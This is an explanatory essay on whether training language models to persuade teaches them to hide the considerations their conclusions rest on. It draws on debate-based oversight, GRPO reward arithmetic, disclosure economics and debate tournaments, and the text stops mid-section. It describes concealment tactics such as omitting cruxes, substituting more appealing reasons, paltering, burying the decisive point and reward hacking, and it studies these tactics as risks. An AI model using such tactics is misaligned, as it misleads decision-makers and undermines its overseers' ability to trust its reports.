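# Does training AI models to win arguments teach them to hide their cruxes?

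## What a crux is and what counts as hiding one

People already use large language models to persuade. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, mention price negotiation, charity appeals and encouragement to join wellness programmes. Developers can also train a model to persuade better by scoring it on what its listener ends up believing or choosing. Such a score favours whatever argument moves the listener, even if it omits the model's cruxes, which are the considerations on which its own conclusion depends. The concern is that this training teaches a model to leave its cruxes out. Most experiments in the area measure something related but different, such as invented evidence or how often a judge reaches the right answer.

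### Cruxes and double cruxes

A person's crux is a consideration that would change their conclusion if they changed their mind about it. One can test for a crux by reversing the consideration, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the conclusion changes. The Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation that teaches reasoning skills, developed the idea as part of a technique for resolving disagreements.

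In the usual illustration, from the discussion site LessWrong, two people disagree about whether it is safe to swim in a lake. One believes there are crocodiles in the water and the other believes there are none. Either would change their mind about swimming if persuaded about the crocodiles, so whether there are crocodiles is a crux for each of them. A crux shared by both sides of a disagreement is called a double crux. The temperature of the water may also come up, but if neither would change their answer over it, it is only a supporting point.

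Duncan Sabien gives a less tidy example in *Double Crux*, a chapter of the Center's handbook. Someone thinks schools should have dress codes because they reduce distraction and make the differences between rich and poor students less visible. Clear evidence that dress codes do neither might end that person's support. If it doesn't, the person has discovered that they had other, unstated reasons. Sabien's more formal account begins with two people who disagree about a statement A. They look for a statement B that they also disagree about and that could change either one's mind about A. They can make progress without settling B if they accept the same conditionals, for instance that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying and should not if they don't. Controlled studies of argument could test whether people manage this in real disputes, but Sabien presented the technique as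 one that nobody had yet formally studied.

The test has a known weakness when a person holds a belief for two reasons, either of which would be enough alone. *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy survey of what it is to hold a belief for a reason, compares this to a table with a leg at each corner and a fifth in the centre. The four outer legs could hold the table up without the centre leg, and vice versa, so someone who took away only the centre leg would wrongly conclude that it supported nothing. Similarly, removing one reason at a time can fail to reveal any crux for a belief that rests on two. The remedy is to remove reasons in combination, and the crux is then the claim that at least one of them holds.

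Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes a philosophical account very close to the crux test. On this account, a belief rests on a reason if the believer is disposed to revise or abandon the belief on losing that reason. The word "revise" matters because many conclusions are probabilities, so a crux may move a conclusion a long way without reversing it. Sabien's technique covers the case where one person thinks a claim is 60% likely and another thinks it is 90% likely.

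### Stated reasons and actual reasons

People often give a reason that fails the crux test. In *Is That Your True Rejection?*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes strangers who reject his views on superintelligence and explain that he has no PhD. They do not raise this objection when the subject is human rationality. Yudkowsky argues that a doctorate would not change their minds, because they would then ask for tenure at a major university. On his account, they rejected the idea instantly because it resembled science fiction or a doomsday cult. When asked "Why not?", they then searched for a justification and stopped at the first respectable one.

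Yudkowsky uses "true reason" to mean whichever causes were decisive "as a matter of historical fact", which may be quite different from the best reason offered. He advises that if a venture capitalist turns down a young company because its sales are growing too slowly, the founders should consider whether faster growth would change the answer before they spend a year on it. This is the crux test applied to somebody else's refusal. His evidence is anecdotal, but the examples are easy to recognise.

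The decisive cause of a belief can stop being its crux over time. Most people who believe that tigers are native to Asia have forgotten how they came to believe it, so the original cause no longer supports the belief. A listener needs to know what would change the speaker's conclusion now.

The reason someone hides can be worse than the reason they state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example from the philosopher Keith Lehrer. A lawyer's client has evidently committed seven murders, and everyone assumes that the client committed an eighth. The superstitious lawyer reads the cards and concludes that the client is innocent of the eighth. The lawyer then goes back over the evidence and finds a complicated but correct argument for the same conclusion. The crimes are so horrible that the argument alone could never have convinced the lawyer, and only faith in the cards does.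 Philosophers disagree about whether the lawyer knows that the client is innocent. In court, the lawyer would surely present the argument and not mention the cards. The jury would hear sound reasoning and nothing false, but would not learn what the lawyer's belief rests on. That omission hardly matters for deciding who committed the eighth murder, but it matters a great deal to a juror who wants to know how far to trust the lawyer's judgement in the next case.

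### Training a model to persuade

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scoring rule assigns the attempt a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model's policy is the probability it currently assigns to each possible response in each situation. A rollout is one complete response sampled from the policy. Because sampling involves chance, two rollouts on the same question can give different reasons and even different answers. Many models also write out intermediate steps before the final answer. Developers can often see this reasoning when the listener cannot, and it may not match the process that produced the answer.

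In persuasion training, the reward depends on a judge, the person or model whose verdict decides who wins. Wei and colleagues trained a model to act as prosecutor in criminal cases tried between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The prosecutor receives a fixed list of evidence and sends three messages to another model acting as juror, which reports a probability of conviction after each one. The reward is the juror's final probability minus the starting one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. If the juror starts at 0.1 and finishes at 0.8, the reward is 0.7 before the bonus, regardless of which arguments persuaded the juror. A persuasion objective is any reward that depends on what a listener ends up believing or choosing. An outcome-only reward is one that, like this one, ignores how the listener got there.

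This research often uses two setups. In consultancy, one model argues to a judge without an opponent, though the judge may ask questions. In debate, two models argue against each other before the judge. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) used both, with three turns for each participant. The case for using debate to supervise AI assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

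### Three senses of the word

Suppose that a manufacturer asks a model which of two firms, Alder and Birch, should supply a component, and gives it a file on both. The model recommends Alder. The deciding factor is timing. Alder expects to deliver on 3 March, a week before the production line starts, but has not confirmed the date. If the file gave 24 March instead, the model would recommend Birch. The purchasing manager, who makes the decision, reads a memo in which the model argues, correctly, that Alder is 6% cheaper and has a good reputation in the trade.

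The model's belief rests on the delivery date, so that is its belief crux. The truth crux is the fact that determines whether the recommendation is right, and it may be different. Perhaps Alder's component warps in the heat of the machine, which would make Birch the better choice even if Alder delivers on time, and neither the model nor the manager has checked. The verdict crux is what the manager's decision depends on, which may be price alone if the manager signs anything under budget.

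Researchers use the word in more than one of these senses. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models find informative questions, defines a crux as a sub-question whose answer should shift beliefs about a larger one. If the larger question is whether the United States will have a recession within two years, a good candidate is whether investment in AI data centres will level off or shrink in the next six months. A poor one is whether the economy will "show signs of weakness", which is too vague to resolve. This definition is close to the truth sense because it doesn't depend on anyone's private reasons. Dai and colleagues score a crux by its value of information, which is how much learning its answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the larger question. They estimate this from movements in prediction-market prices. Those prices reflect what traders believe,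 so even this score measures the truth only indirectly.

*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) uses "crux" in a way closer to the belief sense, and looks for sub-questions on which a model's rollouts disagree. The reward in the Old Bailey experiment tracks the verdict crux, because it rises with anything that sways the juror.

The difference matters most when somebody else chooses the speaker's side. As Carro and colleagues point out, a model assigned to defend an answer does not necessarily believe it, even when the answer is correct. They measured belief by consistency. Each of four models answered 300 questions of moral judgement and opinion five times, and then answered reworded versions. The researchers discarded every question on which any model's answer changed under rewording, which left 145. If a model that favours Alder is told to argue for Birch,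 it does not believe that Birch is better, so it cannot honestly name a belief crux for the position it is defending. It still has a belief crux for its actual view, namely the date, and it may also have a good idea of what the truth depends on. Anyone who complains that a debater hid its crux has to specify which of these the debater should have disclosed.

Some critics deny that language models have beliefs. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of models' indifference to truth, instead uses an "effective belief", estimated from the probability a model gives to a statement being true. The crux test doesn't require even that estimate. An experimenter can change the delivery date in the file, sample many rollouts, and count how often the recommendation switches to Birch. This works well for facts in the file, but less well for background knowledge and habits acquired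 in training, because there is no line of text to edit.

### Four ways of hiding a crux

The simplest way to hide a crux is to leave it out. The model recommends Alder, lists the contract terms, and never mentions delivery. Reber and colleagues give the example of a coding agent (a model that writes and runs software) that skips every input that crashes its program. The agent has in effect assumed that the skipped inputs do not matter. A researcher's decision to accept the code depends on that assumption, but the agent has not stated it. Omission is no longer enough if a manager asks when the parts will arrive, because the model must then disclose the date, evade the question or lie.

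Substitution is more active. The model gives a more appealing reason in place of the crux, as in the memo about price and reputation, and the manager infers that these settled the matter. Paltering is closely related. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines it as the active use of truthful statements to create a misleading impression. In one example, a recruiter has found only one suitable candidate, Claire, and wants a strong bargaining position. The recruiter tells her, accurately, that more than 100 people applied and that the ten strongest got interviews. This suggests to Claire that she has serious rivals, though no other candidate is suitable. Paltering requires an aim to mislead, whereas a speaker can substitute a reason in good faith.

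Whether a substitution contains a false statement depends on its exact wording. "Alder is cheaper, and I recommend Alder" contains none, but "I recommend Alder because it is cheaper" is false because it misreports the model's reasons. Anyone who checked the second statement against the file would still find the price correct.

A speaker can also bury the crux among other points. Sabien observes that someone who wants to win an argument may, consciously or not, hide the true crux in a list of eleven supporting points so that the opponent wastes time on the others. In the supplier case, the memo would list a dozen items, with "expected delivery 3 March" ninth. A checker who searched for the crux would find it, but the manager could not tell how much it matters. To disclose a crux, the speaker therefore has to mention the fact and convey that the conclusion depends on it.

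Finally, the speaker may not know the crux. The model might sincerely report that price and reputation decided its recommendation, even though editing the price in the file changes nothing and editing the date reverses the recommendation. Yudkowsky's strangers are in this position, and Reber and colleagues found that models are often poor at predicting their own cruxes. The manager cannot tell this memo from one that deliberately substitutes other reasons for the crux. The two problems need different remedies, because an incentive to be candid cannot make a speaker disclose a crux it is unable to identify.

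Someone can hide a crux without saying anything false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person so that the person will believe it. Silence and misleading truths are not lies under this definition. Suppose John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary went out with Valentino the night before, but she does not lie if she replies that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true. Some philosophers also count withholding information in order to deceive as lying. Under either definition, a fact-checker would find nothing to correct in Mary's answer.

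### Why fabrication is a different fault

Fabrication is an evidential claim that the material given to the speaker does not support. Wei and colleagues separate it from misrepresentation, which distorts evidence that the speaker does have. The model would be fabricating if it wrote that Alder had never missed a deadline when the file contained no delivery record. If the file recorded two late deliveries in ten, calling this a spotless history would be misrepresentation. Fabrication need not be deliberate, since a model may fail to notice that a claim has no support.

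A checker can detect fabrication by comparing each claim with the file, but detecting a hidden crux requires knowing what the conclusion depends on, which the file does not contain. Wei and colleagues audited their prosecutor for eleven kinds of misaligned persuasion, including false information, threats and impersonating an authority. The list does not include failing to state one's own crux, so a memo that argued accurately from price and reputation might well pass the audit.

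Liang and colleagues offer some evidence that paltering, or misleading people with true statements, deserves separate attention. They studied a shopping assistant before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward reflects people's ratings, and estimated how much each kind of misleading text reduced the value of the buyer's eventual choice. The estimated harm from paltering rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, while the harm from unverified claims changed little, from 0.58 to 0.53. But paltering in their sense is not the same as hiding a belief crux. In their example of an investment fund, the adviser praises past returns and omits the high risks. The risks matter to the buyer's decision, but nothing shows that the adviser's own recommendation depended on them.

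A model can also fabricate a fact without hiding the crux. It could write that everything depends on delivery by 3 March, and falsely claim that Alder has guaranteed the date. The manager would still know exactly which fact to check.

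## How a reward for winning selects which reasons get stated

A model can leave out its crux without deciding to hide it. If arguments that omit the crux tend to earn more reward, training will lead the model to omit it more often.

### From scores to habits

A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced. As the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes it, the model produces a group of G responses to the same question, and each response i receives a reward R_i. The procedure then computes an advantage for each response:

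$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the group's rewards spread. A response that scores above the group's mean has a positive advantage, and training makes such responses more likely and those below the mean less likely.

Suppose a developer uses this method to train the model that recommends Alder over Birch. The model writes four memos in favour of Alder. A second model, standing in for the purchasing manager, reads each memo and reports how likely it is to choose Alder. Each memo's reward is the rise in that probability. The scores below are invented.

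| Memo | Reasons it gives | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Price and reputation | 0.60 | +1.07 |
| 2 | A dozen points, with the delivery date ninth | 0.50 | +0.53 |
| 3 | Price alone | 0.40 | 0 |
| 4 | States that the choice depends on delivery by 3 March, which Alder has not confirmed | 0.10 | −1.60 |

The mean reward is 0.40 and the standard deviation is about 0.187, so the first memo's advantage is 0.20 divided by 0.187. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of the method, notes that the result also depends on the convention for computing the standard deviation. Dividing the squared differences by three instead of four would shrink every advantage here by about 13%, without changing any sign. All four memos may be accurate, but the manager can learn what the recommendation depends on only from the fourth, and training makes that memo less likely.

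The update affects the whole memo, not just the sentence about delivery. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when the reward depends only on the outcome, every token (a word or part of a word) in a response receives the same advantage. The polite opening of memo 4 therefore becomes less likely along with its crux. The model learns little about cruxes from a single group, but over thousands of groups the effects on polite openings should roughly cancel out if openings don't affect the score. Disclosure will become rarer if memos that disclose score lower on average than memos that don't, and more common if they score higher. Small effects add up over many updates. For example, if a model discloses its crux half the time and each update multiplies the odds of disclosure by 0.95, it will disclose about 7% of the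 time after 50 updates.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify a slight preference. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that advantages are larger for questions whose responses get nearly equal scores. If the four memos had scored 0.42, 0.41, 0.40 and 0.37, their advantages would have been identical to those in the table. A judge who only slightly prefers memos without the crux can therefore influence the model as much as one who strongly prefers them, unless random variation in the scores obscures the difference.

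GRPO limits how far a single update can usefully shift the probability of a response, and it penalises drift from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. Developers use the penalty partly to prevent reward hacking, where a model raises the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The penalty would preserve some of the candour of a model that started out candid. But it discourages all departures from the reference model, including improvements, and it doesn't push a model that rarely stated its cruxes to state them more often.

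None of this requires the model to intend to conceal anything, because memo 1 earns the same reward whether the model wrote it sincerely or to mislead. Even if the judge would have rewarded stating the date, training cannot teach the model to do so when none of the four sampled memos mentions delivery, because the group then contains no comparison between stating the date and omitting it.

### When stating a crux pays

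Whether disclosure scores higher than concealment depends on the judge and on who else is speaking. A small model, meant only as an illustration, makes the trade-off explicit. It measures the judge's opinion in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the speaker is right to the probability that the speaker is wrong. If the judge starts at 50%, a gain of 0.2 in log-odds raises the probability that the speaker is right to about 55%, and a loss of 0.8 lowers it to about 31%.

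Stating the crux adds *a* to the judge's log-odds, perhaps because the judge finds candour reassuring. With probability *r* it also invites an attack, which costs *b*. The expected effect is *a* − *rb*. Omitting the crux costs *c* if a rival raises it, which happens with probability *s*, so the expected effect is −*sc*. Disclosure pays when

$$a - rb > -sc, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad s > \frac{rb - a}{c}$$

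Let *a* = 0.2, *r* = 0.5, *b* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.7. Disclosure then leaves the speaker 0.2 worse off on average. With no rival to raise the crux, *s* is zero, so silence carries no penalty and is the better choice. Disclosure becomes the better choice once *s* passes 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29.

The result depends on how harshly the judge treats an exposed omission. If *c* were 0.15, silence would be the better strategy even if the opponent were certain to raise the crux, because the loss from getting caught would be smaller than the expected loss from disclosure. Raising *s* alone is also hard, because an opponent who might expose an omitted crux can also attack a disclosed one. Suppose a capable opponent raises *s* from 0 to 0.4 and *r* from 0.5 to 0.9. The expected loss is then 0.52 for disclosure and 0.28 for silence, so silence is still the better strategy even though *s* has passed the old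 threshold.

The exact threshold would differ if the reward were measured in probabilities, as in the Old Bailey experiment, because a given shift in log-odds changes a nearly certain judge's probability less than an undecided judge's. The more serious simplification is the assumption that a speaker loses nothing by omitting the crux if no rival raises it, since a judge who knows that the speaker wants to win might hold the omission against them.

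### What a listener can infer from silence

Economists have studied this possibility since the early 1980s. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns more when the buyer buys more. He can report or conceal any of the data but cannot misreport them, for instance because a demonstration would expose a false claim. If communication is free and the buyer can detect that something is missing, the buyer assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

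The reasoning is known as unravelling. Suppose sellers hold certificates grading their products from 1 to 5, with each grade equally common, and a buyer pays the expected grade. If every seller kept quiet, the buyer would pay 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would do better to show their certificates. The buyer would then pay silent sellers only 2, the average of the remaining grades, so sellers with a 3 would show theirs. That would lower the price paid to silent sellers to 1.5, so sellers with a 2 would show theirs too, and the buyer could infer that any silent seller has a 1.

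The other standard source for the result is Grossman (1981), *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, describe the speaker in both models as one who "must tell the truth but not necessarily the whole truth". This speaker is close to a persuader that never fabricates but chooses what to mention. If the theorem applied, such a persuader would gain nothing by hiding its cruxes.

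The theorem assumes the buyer knows that the seller has a certificate. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) study speakers who may have no evidence and cannot prove that they have none. Suppose half of the sellers in the example never had their products graded. Sellers with a 1 or a 2 can now hide among them. The buyer values a silent seller's product at about 2.57. A seller with a 3 therefore still gains by disclosing, but unravelling stops there because a seller with a 2 gains by keeping quiet.

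Both cases arise with a language model's cruxes. If the judge knows that the file contains a delivery date, it can ask for the date and assume the worst about a memo that omits it. But the judge often cannot tell whether the model knows that its recommendation depends on the date, and Reber and colleagues' results suggest that a model may leave out a crux because it is unaware of it. A judge that penalised every omission would therefore also penalise models that were not hiding anything.

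These theorems also assume that the buyer reasons flawlessly about the seller's motives. Milgrom's salesman can persuade buyers much more easily if they take what they hear at face value. A judge used in training may do the same, and the reward will then favour whatever the judge fails to question.

### The clever arguer

Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* examines the same problem through the reasons a speaker does state. One of two sealed boxes contains a diamond, and imperfect signs, such as a blue stamp, suggest which. The boxes' owners bid to hire a clever arguer, and the owner of box B wins. The arguer first writes at the foot of a page that box B contains the diamond, then lists above it every sign that favours B and none that favours A. Yudkowsky contends that the written conclusion is evidence only of who paid more, because the arguer would have written it whatever the signs were.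 If a curious inquirer instead lists all the signs first and then puts the chance of B at 85%, that estimate depends on the boxes.

A debater assigned to a side is in the arguer's position. The purchasing model's position is mixed. It based its recommendation on the evidence in the file, so the recommendation is informative, and only the reasons in the memo were chosen to please the manager. If the model could also choose which firm to recommend, and were rewarded only for persuasion, training would favour recommending whichever firm was easier to argue for, and the recommendation would become less informative.

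The listed signs are still true, and a listener cannot simply ignore them. In a companion essay, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky imagines a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both kinds of coin equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. What this implies depends on how the speaker chose what to report:

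- A speaker who had decided in advance to report those three flips, whatever they showed, has given good evidence. The chance that the coin favours heads is 89%.
- If the speaker always reports three heads, picked at random, whenever there are at least three to report, the chance is about 59%.
- If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips were tails and the chance is only 6%.

A listener who knows the speaker's rule for choosing what to say can recover the right probability from the same true sentence. Without knowing the rule, the listener may put the probability far too high or far too low. Yudkowsky also warns against using this point to dismiss any unwelcome argument as selected, since a fact is still true even when someone had a motive for mentioning it.

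The blogger dkl9 (2023) argues in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that a convincing case should still raise the listener's confidence somewhat, even if the arguer chose the conclusion in advance, because convincing cases are harder to make for false claims than for true ones. A commenter on *What Evidence Filtered Evidence* makes the converse point that if an arguer with every incentive to impress offers only weak and unusual evidence, the listener should suspect that better evidence doesn't exist.

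The reply is sound, but training can erode the difference it relies on. Suppose a speaker can make a convincing case for 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. A listener who starts at 50% and hears a convincing case should move to 75%. If training raises those figures to 98% and 80%, the listener should move only to 55%, because a convincing case is now weaker evidence that a claim is true. A listener who still moved to 75% would be overconfident, and a speaker rewarded according to the listener's belief would benefit from that error.

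### Choosing what to find out

The speakers discussed so far already have their evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow study a speaker who chooses what evidence to gather and must then report the result in full. In their main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor and the judge both initially believe there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt seems at least as likely as innocence. If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants.

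The prosecutor can do better with a less revealing investigation. Out of 100 defendants, the best one incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent, and clears the other 40. An incriminating result therefore means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so the judge convicts 60 people. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that convicting is rational even though the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why.

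The prosecutor in this story hides nothing, because when the choice is made there is nothing yet to hide. A model that runs its own searches could do the same by choosing not to ask Alder to confirm the delivery date. The manager may approve without confirmation, and asking could only produce bad news. Requiring the model to report everything it learns would not remove this incentive. The manager would see the model's belief crux but would never learn whether Alder will deliver in time, which is the truth crux.

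The result assumes that the speaker has no private information when choosing the investigation, and that the listener sees which investigation the speaker chose. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that this is realistic in some settings, such as when clinical trials are publicly registered before anyone enrols. A manager reading a model's memo usually has no list of the searches the model might have run. A developer could supply one by logging the model's searches, but the log would not include searches the model never considered.

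The theory also limits what persuasion can achieve against a rational judge. No method of communication could get the judge in the example to convict more than 60% of defendants. Nor could it change the judge's average belief, since the 60 defendants given a 50% chance of being guilty and the 40 given no chance average out to the original 30%. In the Old Bailey experiment, the reward is set by the rise in the juror's probability of conviction. If the juror began with accurate estimates and fully allowed for how the prosecutor selects its arguments, that rise would average zero across cases, however skilled the prosecutor. A prosecutor that reliably earns more than zero must be correcting poor starting estimates, exploiting the juror's failure to allow for selection, or both, and the reward alone doesn't show which.

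### Adding a rival

A rival can bring out reasons that a party would rather leave unstated, but does not always do so. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examined the conventional view that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information, assuming that the decision maker can verify what they say. It found that competition may be unnecessary when the decision maker is sophisticated and well informed about the issues and the parties' motives. When the decision maker is neither, competition is not generally sufficient, but it can be if the parties' interests are opposed enough. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarises the condition as requiring that, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known.

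Yudkowsky accepts that two clever arguers on opposite sides are almost as good as one curious inquirer, at least when there are only two options, but he doubts that this extends to many-sided questions. A debate between Alder and Birch over a shared file fits the two-option case fairly well. The debater for Birch has a strong incentive to point out that Alder has not confirmed its date, so the manager will probably hear about it even if the debater for Alder says nothing. But if neither debater has tested Alder's component in the heat, neither will reveal that it warps.

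Gentzkow and Kamenica also show that competition can reduce how much information gets revealed. Two companies each sell a drug that works well for 20% of patients, independently of the other. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug has a better than even chance of working well for them. Each company decides whether to let patients find out if its own drug suits them. If neither does, each sells to 25% of patients. If both do, each sells to 34%, so companies acting together would tell patients everything. But if only one does, it sells to 20% and its rival sells to 40%. Each company therefore sells more by keeping quiet, whatever the other does, so neither reveals anything.

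The outcome changes if each company can also test the other's drug. Each would then be willing to publish its rival's results, and full disclosure becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither company gains by changing only its own choice. Gentzkow and Kamenica generalize this to the condition that every speaker, whatever the others reveal, can alone add enough information to reach any more informative outcome that all the speakers could have produced together. When this condition holds, competing speakers never leave the listener less informed than colluding ones would, whatever each speaker wants. Competition can leave the listener less informed than collusion when the condition fails, and does so for some preferences.

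A debater's belief crux resembles a drug that only its maker can test. The debater for Birch can read the file but cannot observe what moved the model on the other side, so Gentzkow and Kamenica's guarantee that competition helps does not apply. It might still help, and a rival built from the same model might guess the crux well, but the judge could not confirm the guess from the debate alone.

The guarantee has other requirements that debates can violate. Speakers must reveal their information simultaneously, but debaters take turns and may withhold information for fear of the response. Speakers must also be able to gather and reveal information without effort or expense. Finally, the listener must be able to process everything effortlessly, so that no speaker can keep the listener from taking in what another reveals. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover debates where a crux is buried ninth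 in a list of twelve or an argument is too tangled for the judge to check.

A second speaker can lead the first to disclose more or less, depending on whether concealing or disclosing is costly. In the model of Kartik and colleagues, two speakers hold independent evidence and each wants to push the decision maker's belief in a fixed direction. If disclosing and concealing are both free, the second speaker doesn't affect what the first discloses. If concealing is costly, the first speaker discloses more, because it expects the other's evidence to move the decision maker back towards the truth, which reduces the gain from concealing. If disclosing is costly, the same expectation makes a speaker with favourable evidence less willing to reveal it, since the other's evidence will move the decision maker's belief part of the way anyway. The decision maker can then be worse off with two speakers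 than with one, even if the speakers want opposite things.

This suggests that adding an opponent works better alongside a penalty for concealment. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which American regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over eleven years. The regulators could impose the fine because they could establish what Honda had left out. A judge who wanted to penalise a hidden belief crux would first have to establish what the crux was, and the model's own word is weak evidence. Kartik and colleagues study a setting where a speaker always wants to push the listener's belief in the same direction, and they find that claims nobody can verify have no influence there in equilibrium. A judge with only the memo and the file cannot verify the statement "I would recommend Birch if Alder's delivery slipped to 24 March", because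 only running the crux test on the model itself would make it verifiable.

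## What debate tournaments do to debaters' arguments and beliefs

Student debaters argue for sides they did not choose, and judges rank them by how persuasive they are, so they were rewarded for persuasion long before language models were. Tournament organisers have spent years refining rules to stop people from winning with bad arguments. Tournaments therefore offer evidence on whether such rules lead debaters to reveal their cruxes, and on whether arguing for a side changes what the speaker believes.

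### British Parliamentary and policy debate

The World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC) uses the British Parliamentary format. WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023) contains rules that senior judges compiled for the 2015 championship. WUDC overhauled the manual in 2021 and updated it for the 2026 championship, so some details may have changed.

Each debate has four teams of two, with two teams for the motion and two against. Organisers announce the motion and the sides 15 minutes before the debate starts. During that time partners may confer only with each other, and they may not look anything up online. Each of the eight debaters then gives one seven-minute speech. The judges rank the teams, which earn three points for first place, two for second, one for third and none for last. They also give each speaker a mark out of 100, and these marks break ties between teams with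 equal points after the preliminary rounds.

Between the first and last minutes of a speech, opponents may offer a "point of information", a comment or question lasting up to 15 seconds. The speaker chooses which offers to accept but should accept at least one, because refusing them all makes judges less confident that the speaker's arguments could survive an attack. After making the point, the opponent must sit down, and can follow up on an evasive answer only if the speaker accepts another point.

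Judges have to imagine themselves as an "ordinary intelligent voter", who follows the news closely, has no specialist knowledge or settled view on the motion, and isn't fooled by sophistry. They assess the arguments they hear and set aside their own knowledge of the subject, unless a claim contradicts common knowledge or is wildly implausible. This helps keep judges' own opinions out of the result. But a false, plausible specialist claim can also help a team win if no opponent challenges it, without anyone in the room noticing the truth crux.

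American policy debate gives debaters far more time to prepare. Each round has two teams of two, and debaters argue the same topic for a whole season, switching sides between rounds. According to *The Wild World of Policy Debate*, debaters may research as much as they like beforehand, and the best spend about ten weeks of the summer at camps preparing for the coming year. Debaters often read their speeches from a computer. Most rounds have one judge, and the most important have five. Judges should arrive without preconceptions, but debaters rank them, which suggests that judges differ in what persuades them.

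### Rules that bring out the decisive issue

Under WUDC's rules, a team gets no credit for being persuasive about something irrelevant. Suppose the motion is that assassination is a legitimate tool of foreign policy. The opposition argues that assassination violates international law. The government side accepts this but argues that an illegal act can still be legitimate. The opposition then gains nothing by proving further that assassination is illegal. It has to show that illegality makes an act illegitimate, because that is what the two sides now disagree about. Narrowing the debate to this disagreement resembles the search for a double crux.

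The last speaker on each side, called the whip, has to summarise the debate, and a good whip identifies the main points of disagreement. Debaters also practise "weighing", which means comparing how much each point matters. A government whip might concede that a policy would cost money but argue that the lives it would save matter more. When both sides weigh well, the judge has a clear idea of what the decision depends on. The opposition whip, who speaks last, may not add new arguments because nobody could answer them, so the opposition can't save its decisive argument for the final speech.

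Yet debaters have a reason to call an issue decisive only if they expect to win on it. A team losing the argument about legality will try to persuade the judge that a different issue should decide the round. Because speakers don't choose their side, the issue they call decisive may have nothing to do with what they believe. Weighing may disclose a verdict crux, the issue that decides the round, but the format doesn't require speakers to disclose a belief crux, the issue that would change their own minds.

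The rules also discourage concessions. Teams on the same side must not contradict each other, and a speaker who does so gets little if any credit for the argument. If a speaker notices that a colleague's main argument has failed, WUDC rules allow the speaker to argue that their side should win "even if" the colleague was wrong, so a side can abandon a reason and keep its conclusion. No reason is a crux for the side a speaker is assigned, because the speaker would have taken the same side without it.

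### Rules that help to cover it up

The World Universities Debating Championship tells judges to give some credit to any reasonably plausible argument until an opponent rebuts it. An argument that every other team ignores keeps that credit even after the debate has moved on. Without this rule, teams could defeat a strong argument by ignoring it. But the rule also rewards a speaker for making more arguments than the opponents have time to answer.

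Suppose a speaker makes twelve points in 30 seconds each, and an opponent needs 45 seconds to rebut each one. In a seven-minute speech, the opponent can rebut at most nine, which leaves three unanswered and almost no time for the opponent's own case. If only one of the twelve is decisive, the opponent has to guess which. A purchasing manager has the same difficulty with a memo that lists Alder's delivery date ninth among a dozen points.

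Judging at the World Universities Debating Championship (WUDC) limits how much debaters gain by making many arguments quickly. Judges weigh arguments by their importance to the debate and the reasons behind them rather than counting them, so an opponent can spend 20 seconds explaining why eight of twelve points would not matter even if they were true. Judges also give no credit for arguments they cannot understand, so speaking faster eventually stops helping. Policy debaters speak much faster, some too fast for an untrained listener to follow. If the judge treats every unanswered point as conceded, a weak argument is worth making whenever it takes longer to answer than to state.

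A rulebook is evidence of the incentives debaters face, but not of how debaters and judges behave. Judges may reward buried arguments more often than they should, or debaters may weigh issues honestly out of habit. Only a study of real speeches and scores could show how often debaters leave a decisive point unstated.

### How arguing for a side changes beliefs

Researchers have studied debaters' beliefs much more directly. For *Self-Persuasion* (2022), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele ran field experiments at four British Parliamentary tournaments, two in person in Munich and Rotterdam and two hosted online by societies in Amsterdam and London. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries on 19 motions. Organisers assigned sides at random, so a systematic difference in belief between the two sides must result from the assignment, an effect the researchers call self-persuasion.

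Debaters answered a first survey before they knew any of the motions. In each round they answered another after the 15 minutes of preparation, and a third after the debate but before hearing who had won. The surveys covered three things:

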